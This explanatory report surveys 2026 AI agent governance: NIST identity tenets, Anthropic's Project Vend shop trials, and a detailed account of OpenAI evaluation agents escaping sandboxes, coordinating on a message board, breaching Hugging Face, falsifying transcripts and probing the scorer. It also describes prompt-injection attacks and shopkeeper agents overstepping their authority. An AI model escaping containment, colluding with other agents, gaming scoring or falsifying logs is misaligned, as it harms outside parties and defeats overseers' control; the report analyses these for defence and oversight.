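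On 27 October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out ten principles for avoiding this. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own identity, which an investigator can trace to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and a person should become involved when the stakes rise. The system should keep the agent's permissions separate from its decisions about what to try, and record its actions in a log that the agent cannot alter.

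### One payment from the traveller to the card service

Suppose the traveller has approved £525 for her trip to Lisbon. The airline has received £280, and the hotel is owed £245.

She logs in to the orchestration platform herself to give her approval, so no agent ever receives her password. The platform then issues the orchestrator a token, a digital pass that specifies what its holder may do. The token lists the traveller, the orchestrator, the airline and the hotel, sets a limit of £525 and expires at midnight. The orchestrator cannot charge the card with it and can only delegate, which means passing on part of its authority to another agent.

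To pay the hotel, the orchestrator requests a narrower token for the payment agent, which allows one charge of £245 to this hotel, for this reservation, within ten minutes. The new token must not permit anything that the orchestrator's own token doesn't. This rule isn't enough to limit total spending, because two tokens for £525 would each respect the limit but together allow charges of £1,050. The platform therefore has to keep a running total and ensure that the amount spent plus the amount still available in open tokens never exceeds £525.

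The payment agent then sends the charge and the token to the card service, along with cryptographic proof that the token was issued to this agent, so a thief who copied only the token could not use it. Ordinary code checks the charge against the token and accepts or refuses the charge, and the language model has no influence on that decision. The platform records who approved the payment, which agents passed the authority on, what they charged and whether the charge went through.

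Much of the technology exists. The widely used OAuth 2.0 standard lets one service give another limited access without sharing a password, and an extension called Rich Authorization Requests allows more detailed permissions. NIST considers short-lived, narrowly limited tokens feasible today. Standards for passing the whole chain of delegation from one agent to the next are less mature. Consumers are harder to protect than companies because a traveller can always paste her password into another firm's agent.

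### What identity controls can and cannot stop

If hidden text on a web page causes the payment agent to try to send the £245 to a fraudster, the card service refuses the payment because his account is not in the token. Security engineers call this a "confused deputy" attack, in which somebody without authority tricks a program that has it. Biometric Update points out that stopping it takes several of the tenets together. For instance, a narrow token does little good if the model can get the platform to issue a wider one.

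Limiting an agent's authority can reduce losses more than making it harder to hijack. Suppose an agent can spend up to £5,000 on a card, and a successful attacker takes everything the agent can spend. If 81% of attacks succeed, the average loss is £4,050 per attack. A model that cut the success rate to 11% would lower this to £550. Keeping the weaker model but limiting the agent to £525 would lower it to about £425. Repeated attempts would push the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once towards 100%, but he still could not take more than £525.

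The controls fail if the attack comes before the approval. Hidden text might cause the search agent to recommend a hotel that does not exist. The traveller would then approve the booking, every token would be valid, and the fraudster would receive the £245. Operators still need models that are hard to hijack and a separate check that the hotel is real.

### Testing each requirement

An operator could test the requirements on the travel system as follows.

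| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| Every agent has its own identity | Make one charge through the payment agent and another by hand from the traveller's account. The record must show which was which. |
| Authority shrinks as it passes down | On a new trip with a limit of £525, request a token for £600, then two tokens for £300. The platform must refuse the £600 token and the second £300 token. |
| Least privilege (no more access than the task needs) | Try every tool with every agent's credentials. Only the permitted combinations may work. |
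| Access is temporary and revocable | Withdraw the traveller's approval during a run and measure how long any token, including those already passed on, continues to work. |
| The model does not decide what is allowed | Replace the payment agent's model with a small program that requests forbidden charges. None may go through. |
| A person approves risky actions | Mix a few wrong requests with ordinary ones and count how many of them test users approve. |
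| Agents cannot alter the record | Try to change or delete an entry with each agent's credentials. The attempt must fail or leave a visible trace. |

Most of these tests are cheap because they check ordinary code. A platform with 200 agents and 50 tools has 10,000 agent-tool pairs, and a program can try them all with no model fees. The test with the replaced model needs no attack texts, since it starts from the assumption that the agent has already been hijacked. Developers can repeat it unchanged after every update.

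NIST warns that people who receive too many approval requests start to click "allow" without reading them. A platform could therefore pass every technical test and still be unsafe. To find out whether users are still reading the requests, an operator has to watch real people over days or weeks, and may discover that fewer requests make the system safer.

### Are voluntary standards enough?

Nobody has to follow any of these documents, and several are unfinished.

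| Date in 2026 | Step | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January | Request for information on agent security | Closed on 9 March |
| 30 January | NIST AI 800-2 on automated benchmarks | Published as a first draft, with comments until 31 March |
| February | Concept paper on agent identity | Published as a draft, followed by more than 600 responses |
| 17 February | AI Agent Standards Initiative | Launched with a promise of research and guidelines |
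| July | AITE testbed with withheld data | Open, starting with image analysis |
| 27 October | Ten tenets for agent identity | Published as a blog post |
| Not announced | Practice guide on agent identity | Promised, with worked examples from laboratory demonstrations |

NIST acknowledges that current technology does not fully meet every tenet. One planned demonstration concerns agents in software development, according to FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*.

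The main argument for voluntary standards is that the technology is changing too fast for law. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity work, told a conference that standards are normally much more mature before his team begins this kind of project, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. If lawmakers had passed a law in February 2026, they would have had to choose between protocols that engineers were still designing. NIST went from a concept paper to ten principles in about eight months, but it has not yet produced the practice guide that would show companies how to apply them.

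Companies also hold much of the knowledge, and they may share more with an agency that cannot punish them. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with AI developers, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers often supplied models with weakened safeguards for testing. Companies also have their own reason to cooperate, because their systems need to work together. A hotel's card service has to understand tokens from many platforms, so a platform that invents its own format loses business.

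But this incentive applies to a token's format, not to how narrowly it limits access. A platform can use OAuth 2.0 and still give an agent access to the whole card. Narrow permissions take work to set up, and when they fail to protect someone, the traveller, the hotel or the card company may bear the loss instead of the platform. NIST's August post is evidence of the problem, because people now share passwords with agents even though security professionals have warned against sharing them for as long as passwords have existed.

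Other voluntary guidance does little for victims of hijacking. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that the federal incident practices of October 2026 treat an action caused by hidden instructions as "instructed", which largely excludes hijacking. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed.

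Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer who spoke at the same conference as Galluzzo, said that consumers' legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card rules, and that lasting trust will require regulation. Her example suggests that industry can agree on how a token works, while the law decides who pays when an agent misuses one. If platforms had to cover such losses, they would have a financial reason to adopt the tenets even if the tenets remained voluntary. A government department could create a similar incentive without new legislation by buying only from platforms that pass tests like those in the table, but it would need a finished standard to write into the contract.

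## Anthropic's shop run by an AI agent: a trial with real customers

In spring 2025, Anthropic had an AI agent run a small shop for its staff in San Francisco for about a month. Unlike the tests described so far, this one involved paying customers. Anthropic worked with Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company that also has a part in the UK's public testing arena. *Project Vend*, Anthropic's report on this first phase, shows the shop as a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout.

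The agent, which Anthropic nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the products, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack. It also kept notes, because the shop's full history was too long for the model to read at once. Andon Labs staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. They also played the wholesaler without telling the agent, whose emails never reached anyone outside the experiment. The supply side was therefore partly simulated, although the customers and their money were real.

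The agent's instructions were to make a profit, and Anthropic measured success by the shop's net value over time. The shop lost money, and its net value fell most steeply when the agent bought a large number of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. Anthropic published the financial results of both phases as charts, without stating a total profit or loss.

### The same business in simulation

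Andon Labs had already tested models on a simulated version of this business. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), each agent started with $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The agent ordered goods by email from suppliers simulated by another model, and it instructed a sub-agent to fill the machine and collect the cash. A formula determined customers' purchases by adjusting each product's normal daily sales for price, weekday, season, weather and the variety of products. With a price elasticity of −2, for example, a price 10% above the reference price would cut sales by about 20%.

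The score was the agent's net worth at the end, counting unsold stock at its wholesale price. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218, while the one person who tried the task reached $844 in five hours. But the model's worst run ended with $476 and no sales. The agent treated an order as delivered before it arrived, so it couldn't restock the machine. It then declared the business closed rather than checking again later, and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Other models made the same mistake about deliveries and rarely recovered from it.

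Claudius also lost track of its situation. On 31 March 2025, it invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next day, it said it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected, it tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security team. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode, but long runs can evidently go wrong with or without real customers.

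Other failures appeared only when customers could talk to the agent, since Vending-Bench's simulated customers could only buy or not buy. When Anthropic's employees asked for discounts, Claudius gave many of them discount codes, and it gave some goods away for free. It offered employees 25% off, although they were nearly its only customers. When one of them pointed this out, it announced the end of discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. It also quoted prices for metal cubes without looking up their cost, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

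Andon Labs later made the simulation more realistic. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a version that lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is now the money in the account at the end, which can hide how the agent earned it. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a competition in which three agents ran competing machines and could email each other. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a price floor and broke it shortly afterwards. On average, Claude Opus 5 ended with the most money, $11,182. Real competitors who agree on prices usually break the law, but a score based on profit does not penalise agents for doing so. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, therefore also examines how agents perform at individual sites and over time.

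### A manager and a specialist

Anthropic's second report titled *Project Vend* (2025) covers the next phase of the trial. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It received a customer database, a web browser, a way to collect payment before ordering, and a stock list showing what each item had cost. Anthropic also added two agents. Seymour Cash was to act as chief executive, set sales targets and approve financial decisions. Clothius designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other branded goods.

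The shop did much better and mostly stopped having weeks with a loss. Claudius became reliable at finding goods, pricing them with a margin and completing sales to honest customers. The business also added a second machine in San Francisco and expanded to Anthropic's offices in New York and London.

Anthropic suspects that the shop may have become profitable in spite of its manager. After the manager arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these gave up all the revenue from a sale instead of part of it. The manager refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. In one message, it reported revenue of $2,649.20 towards a target of $15,000 and put the gap at $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low. The two agents sometimes chatted all night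 about "eternal transcendence" until Anthropic changed their prompts.

One likely reason is that both agents used the same model, so the manager tended to miss what Claudius missed. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign. Another employee had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. A manager that checked each proposal against a fixed list of rules might have been more useful than one with a general instruction to lead.

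Clothius was more successful, and many of its products made a decent profit. Anthropic credits the clear division of work, which left Claudius to concentrate on food and drinks. Part of the gain may instead have come from a laser etching machine that Andon Labs bought, which made engraved metal cubes cheaper to produce.

One of the most effective changes was a simple procedure that required Claudius to research both the price and the delivery date before quoting either. Prices and waiting times increased, but the quotes became realistic.

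The agents remained easy to deceive. When someone reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius, which had no authority to hire anyone, tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage. During a vote on the manager's name, it accepted an unsupported claim about how a whole group had voted, then announced that an employee named Mihir was the company's new chief executive, which Anthropic's staff had to reverse. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal, who later tested both setups in their newsroom, also found ways to get goods for free.

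### Better orchestration or a better model?

Project Vend cannot answer this question, because too much changed between its two phases for a comparison of profits to separate the causes. Anthropic changed the model, the tools, the instructions, the number of agents and the number of shops, and kept making changes throughout the second phase. Customers' behavior changed too, as employees grew tired of pressing for discounts.

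Andon Labs could have run a better test. According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), it had by then installed seven vending machines in the offices of several AI companies. It could have kept the model fixed and run each machine with a manager in some fortnights and without one in others, in random order, so that each machine served as its own comparison. Customers who remembered earlier discounts would have blurred the difference, and seven machines would have given only a rough estimate, but the test would have isolated the manager's effect. Repeating it with a second model would show whether a better model makes the manager unnecessary.

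Anthropic's next trial used a design of this kind to compare models rather than arrangements of agents. In *Project Deal* (2026), agents bought and sold the personal belongings of 69 employees, each of whom had $100 to spend. The agents negotiated in four parallel markets, only one of which led to real exchanges. In two of the markets, Anthropic randomly assigned each person's agent either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus agents completed about two more deals per person, and when the same item sold in both markets, it fetched $3.64 more on average with an Opus seller. Because the assignment was random and the instructions were the same, the model probably caused these differences.

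People with weaker agents hardly noticed the difference. Of 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily arise by chance. Customer satisfaction is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what an agent achieved.

### Shops and cafés in 2026

Andon Labs has since moved on to ordinary businesses. In April 2026, it opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco that an agent called Luna manages. According to Fortune (2026), the company's shops and cafés use a lead agent with sub-agents for purchasing, customers and logistics. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which relays a Bloomberg report, lists a budget of $100,000, a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, and Luna's estimate that the shop needs to earn about $500 a day to break even. Andon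 Labs legally employs the staff, and its own people handle personnel matters.

etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that a little over $60,000 of the budget remained after five months. Revenue was about $20,000, or roughly $130 a day, and the fees for the AI model alone were also about $20,000. These figures probably leave out some spending on wages or stock, which Andon Labs presumably pays for separately. The budget fell by $40,000 and the shop took in $20,000, so it spent about $60,000. Rent and model fees would account for some $57,500 of that, leaving almost nothing for wages and stock.

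Luna has made mistakes with prices, such as charging $48 for a book that normally costs $25, and with staff. Andon Labs has had to intervene several times over labour law. In August, Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of the lateness policy it had written, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). At the company's café in Stockholm, another agent ordered 120 eggs although the kitchen has no stove (Willison, 2026).

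Any improvement at Andon Market will be hard to explain, as it was with Project Vend, because the company will switch to better models as they appear, one of its founders told KTVU in *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. It is also hard to tell how much Luna decides. Outsiders asked for logs that separate human decisions from the agent's. In response, Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the agent's name, gives a few examples and an assurance that most decisions involve no human. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in the shop beyond marketing for Andon Labs.

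### Records of agents in use

Developers can also learn from the agents their customers already use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on two sources from late 2025 and early 2026. One is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose sessions the company can follow from start to finish. The other is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models. The sample covers many more uses, but Anthropic cannot link an agent's separate calls into a complete run.

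Half of the periods of unattended work in Claude Code last less than about 45 seconds. The length that only one in a thousand exceeds rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The rise was gradual and did not jump when new models came out, so Anthropic concludes that users' growing trust, harder tasks and product improvements all contributed. This length fell somewhat after mid-January, when the number of users doubled, and Latent Space reports that it recovered with the release of Claude Opus 4.6.

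People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. According to Anthropic, this is because beginners approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

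This is plausible, but the experienced users may have been different from the start. The approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five sessions a day. People who distrusted the tool had probably stopped using it long before. To find out whether habits change with experience, Anthropic would have to follow the same people over time.

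The interruption rate also doesn't show whether people interrupt at the right moments. Users could stop 9% of turns and still miss most of the harmful ones. An operator could check this by having specialists review a random sample of uninterrupted turns.

Among the tool calls from other companies, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample. The 73% is an upper limit because Claude, which classified the calls, sometimes detected a person where there was none.

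To protect privacy, Anthropic's researchers do not read the underlying conversations, and they leave out any group of similar actions that comes from too few customers, so they could miss a dangerous practice at a single company. They also cannot tell whether a financial trade was real or part of a test, or whether a person later reviewed the result in the customer's own system.

Anthropic chose what to measure, used its own model to do much of the measuring and published the results. It also sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in its advice that governments should not require human approval of every action. That advice fits NIST's warning about too many approval requests, but outsiders would need access to the data to check Anthropic's evidence.

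### Releasing an agent in stages

An operator can use such records to decide how much an agent may do. In a staged release, the agent starts with little money and with actions that people can undo, and it gains authority only after a set number of successful runs. A plan for the travel system might look like this:

| Stage | What the agents may do | Most money at risk | Trips without a serious failure before the next stage |
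|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Propose bookings, which staff check and carry out | None | 100 |
| 2 | Make refundable bookings up to £200, with ten unconfirmed trips at a time | £2,000 | 300 |
| 3 | Make refundable bookings up to £500, with 50 unconfirmed trips at a time | £25,000 | 3,000 |
| 4 | Make any booking the traveller approves | Depends on her approval | Monitoring continues |

In the second and third stages, each traveller checks her booking within a day, while she can still cancel it for free. The limit on unconfirmed trips matters because a stopping rule only works once somebody notices the failure. If the system booked 20 trips a day and travellers discovered mistakes only on arrival a month later, it would have booked another 600 trips by then. Staff would enter personal details themselves until the third stage, because nobody can take back a passport number sent to the wrong hotel.

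The stopping rule could halt all new bookings after one charge without approval, or one disclosure of personal data to the wrong recipient, until developers have found the cause. By the rule of three, the second stage would stop about 95% of agents that fail seriously in 1% of trips, and the third about 95% of those that fail in 0.1%. The stopping rule would also halt some good agents. An agent that fails seriously in one of every 10,000 trips would have a 26% chance of failing the third stage.

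Changes to the system are a greater difficulty. At 50 trips a day, the third stage takes 60 days, and the count should start again when the operator changes the model. A company that adopts every new model may never finish. The company could require a new model only to repeat the second stage and pass the regression tests, but it would then have weaker evidence about rare failures.

Project Vend had some of these safeguards. The sums were small, and in the second phase Claudius still could not pay for purchases directly, so a person was involved each time. But Anthropic opened the New York and London shops because employees there asked for them, and joked that a business that could not yet reliably profit from its most popular goods was perhaps not ready to expand abroad.

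### What one small shop can establish

One shop cannot show how often agents fail. Its customers were mostly employees of an AI company who enjoyed looking for weaknesses, which probably made some failures more common than they would be elsewhere. Ordinary customers or professional fraudsters would cause other failures. No human manager ran a similar shop for comparison, so nobody knows how much better a person would have done with the same fridge and colleagues. Companies that benefit from the publicity may also prefer to report the amusing failures.

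But a single case can show that a failure is possible. Few developers would think to test whether an agent agrees to illegal onion contracts or confuses a vote on a name with the election of a chief executive. After seeing these failures, they can write a contract that requires a person to approve any agreement about future prices, or turn the conversation into a regression test. Finding these gaps in an office shop costs only the money lost on a few discounted metal cubes, but the same gaps could cost a large company far more in its purchasing system.

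The argument is strongest when the people who bear the risk have agreed to it. Anthropic's employees knew that their shopkeeper was an AI agent. But Luna did not always tell job applicants in San Francisco that they were talking to an AI agent, and a small budget does not protect them.

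## The July 2026 Hugging Face breach: when the test itself caused harm

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers and had never agreed to take part in a test. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software and thought it had isolated them from the internet.

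Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published a technical report with a timeline that begins in May. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They did not see OpenAI's report in advance or check its claims, so anything outside their own investigation relies on OpenAI's account.

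### A test with impossible tasks

The evaluation, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent receives a program with a known weakness and must turn it into a working attack, using only that weakness. To prove success, the agent must retrieve a "flag", a secret piece of data. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests to find out the most its models could do. It meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other, but they could get software packages from an internal service.

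About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with its safeguards reduced.

Many of ExploitGym's tasks probably have no solution. According to Wijk and colleagues, its creators estimated that 30–40% are unsolvable, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them, or 22%. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. The faulty tasks in τ-bench only distorted scores, but ExploitGym agents that could not succeed in the intended way kept looking for another, and some had enough computing time to continue for days.

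### From the first warnings to the shutdown

The behaviour began in training. On 8 May, an agent that needed files it could not reach for its task tried to get around the internet block and failed. On 12 May, another left a note asking other agents for a missing file, and the next day more agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed the notes and the forbidden access.

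A month later, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to the package service. An alarm on 27 June led staff to the run, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic brought the service down. Staff took it offline, repaired the flaw they had found and allowed cyber evaluations to resume on 7 July. OpenAI admits that the incident response leaders did not yet know about the message board or understand what the messages meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

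By 8 July, agents in the new run were again exchanging messages and had reached the internet. On 9 July, one of them got past the network controls through a different, previously unknown flaw. On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face users' login details, which were already exposed online, and shared them. The attack on Hugging Face's internal systems began the next day. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They also copied four private code repositories. Many of the agents stopped at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

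Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it a day later, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. On 19 July, an alarm went off because agents were now attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. While investigating, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this is how OpenAI found out it was responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced after its break-in.

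OpenAI stopped the evaluation on 20 July and made the incident public the next day. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it.

### What 1,200 agents could do together

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. One agent acted as a coordinator and, while active, sent about 10% of the assignments on the message board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to it. The agents also developed conventions for vetoing or halting actions that might interfere with each other's work, though these did not always prevent conflicts.

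Testing one agent at a time could not have revealed this. Suppose an agent working alone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out of its sandbox. A tester who runs 100 agents separately has a 90% chance of seeing no escape. Among 20,000 agents, about 20 would find a way out. If the agents are isolated, the rest stay inside, but if they can exchange messages, every agent that reads about the discovery can use it.

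To learn how the scoring worked, agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task but would give the others useful information. An agent working alone would gain nothing from such an experiment, because it could no longer use the answer once it had it. "Recruiter" agents looked for participants with little computing time left and pressed them to take part.

A test without other agents also cannot measure how an agent responds to their requests. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. In their recorded reasoning, they often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but gave more weight to helping the group.

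Still, it is unclear how much working as a group helped the agents. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, but they note that some of the coordination may have been a distraction. By 13 July, the agents had not found a general way to cheat the scoring.

Single-agent tests could also have revealed some of the behaviour involved, since the agent that tried to get around the internet block on 8 May was acting alone. A tester could also give one agent prepared messages from simulated colleagues, much as SAP gave its orchestrators mock agents, and count how often it agrees to join an attack. This test would be cheap and fairly safe, but it would show only whether an agent joins a group, not what a large group might organise by itself.

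### The dispute over the motive

OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to cheat by finding solutions to the tasks online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the scoring program worked.

By their account, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags within hours of setting up the message board. They did not submit them right away because they had read the paper on ExploitGym and assumed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained each flag. They spent days trying to get past this check, but OpenAI had not switched one on, so they could have received full marks at once by submitting the flags.

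The two explanations overlap. The search for Hugging Face credentials began when an agent noticed a restricted dataset there with recorded runs of a similar benchmark, which might have contained both solutions and information about scoring. But the explanations call for different preventive measures. If the agents wanted answers, OpenAI could store the answers more securely. If they already had the answers, this would not help, and it would be more useful to remove the impossible tasks or give credit for correctly reporting them as impossible.

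Neither explanation requires that the agent meant to do damage. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was exploring what it could do, with some caution. Hugging Face still had to deal with intruders who had administrator access.

### How independent was the investigation?

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The agreed scope covered 26 June to 13 July and excluded the earlier training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the quality of the safeguards and the planned repairs. Nearly all the records they saw dated from 7 July or later. They could request data but not retrieve it themselves, and they could not run the research model that had carried out most of the attack.

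The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to read most of the material. They report that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and they cannot rule out that it misled them. Agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but better ones would have been harder to find.

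OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report by Wijk and colleagues, who state that, except where they say so, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that they made some decisions about wording and redactions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. They accepted no fee, but in less than a week's work they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, which an investigator without such access would have to pay for.

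The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, and should trace such behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's fixes address the cause. For now, only OpenAI has explained how training produced the behaviour. The company found that cheating increased during training, partly because some of it earned rewards. Unauthorised communication between agents did not become much more common, but its more serious forms increased sharply.

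OpenAI also reports that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and scaffold of its commercial products. This preliminary result is encouraging for customers but less reassuring for a test with tens of thousands of agents, where a few would probably still look for a way out and one might share what it found with the rest.

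### Other tests that went wrong in 2026

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency. Parnes explains that a misunderstanding with the company's evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the internet, while the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. One malicious software package ended up on 15 outside systems. A routine check of the connection before each test might have revealed the missing barrier and prevented Anthropic's breaches. OpenAI's agents, however, had broken through an existing barrier, so OpenAI needed barriers that could withstand an attack by the agents themselves.

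The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of its own cyber tests. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI has described incidents involving the institute as separate from the July breach.

Parnes counts roughly 30 unauthorised actions by agents in training or testing that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. His wider tally, which includes other documented cases, is over 80, and about half of those reached an outside party. Parnes co-founded a security company, so he has an interest in the problem looking large. A count of disclosures also depends on how hard companies look and how much they publish.

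The delays he lists are perhaps more informative. Anthropic took 72 days to discover that a model had sent a made-up tip to the Philadelphia police, and OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach. The nine days between the start of the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's discovery were short by comparison.

### The federal practices of October 2026

On 16 October, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The ten practices are voluntary and mainly address organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision.

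They define a control incident as one or more agents taking "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These safeguards may be explicit or implicit, but they must be intended to limit the task or ensure human oversight. According to National Law Review's summary of the document, a near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

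By these definitions, the failed attempt on 8 May was probably a near-miss, and the internet access on 26 May was a control incident. More than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI would therefore have had an incident to respond to. The table applies each practice to the timeline.

| Phase | Practice | What it asks for | Where it would have applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Minimal access, single-use machines and a short list of permitted connections, on the assumption that agents will find flaws | From May, when many agents shared one login and one package service |
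| Prepare | 2. Staff readiness | Severity scores, drills, outside auditors, and approval by senior leaders before a run starts or resumes | 27 June, when on-call staff saw no need to stop the run |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring | Clear limits for each agent, and monitoring of the model, scaffold, computers and network | 26 May, when a team noticed messages and forbidden internet access |
| Detect | 4. Protection of monitors | Attacks on the monitors as a test, and logs that agents cannot reach | 8–13 July, when agents experimented with falsifying their records |
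| Respond | 5. Evidence | Preserved models, environments and logs, and a search for similar agents | 5 July, when OpenAI kept the data from the package service but leaders did not recognise what the messages meant |
| Respond | 6. Shutdown | An automatic stop for affected runs, and a pause for similar agents | 27 June, when the run continued, and 20 July, when OpenAI stopped the evaluation |
| Recover | 7. Containment before restart | Rebuilt systems, repaired flaws, and evidence that the new controls would have caught the incident | 7 July, when cyber evaluations resumed |
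| Report | 8. Affected parties | Notice to everyone whose systems the agents compromised or exploited | 6 July, when OpenAI told the package software's developer about a flaw, and 20 July, when it told Hugging Face |
| Report | 9. Government | Legally required reports, then voluntary details of incidents and near-misses | From May |
| Report | 10. The public | Details as early as feasible, where appropriate | 21 July, with the first disclosure, and 26 August, with the technical report |

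The agencies wrote the practices after the breach, so their fit is unsurprising. Practices 6 and 7 would probably have made the most difference. If OpenAI had stopped the run on 27 June and paused similar agents, its staff would have had time to find the messages before the agents gained any access to Hugging Face's internal systems.

Practice 7 might not have been enough by itself. One way to satisfy it is to replay the recorded incident and confirm that the new controls stop it. OpenAI had repaired the flaw behind the June compromise, so its system could well have passed a replay, but in July the agents used a different flaw. Like a fixed set of hijacking attacks, a replay tests only what somebody has already tried, so OpenAI would also have needed to let new agents attack the repaired system.

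That kind of test is itself risky. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes the agencies' advice to use AI systems as attackers only where out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems. Organisations that follow OpenAI's recommendation to continuously test their defences with AI agents will need a safe place to do so.

The word "uninstructed" may also be hard to apply. Many of the July agents acted on assignments from other agents. Their actions still count as uninstructed because the definition covers "one or more" agents and the operator had asked none of them to attack Hugging Face. But if an outsider had planted the same messages, the agencies would treat the result as hijacking, not a control incident. Staff who discover suspicious messages cannot know at first who wrote them, so they would do better to stop the agents and classify the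 incident later.

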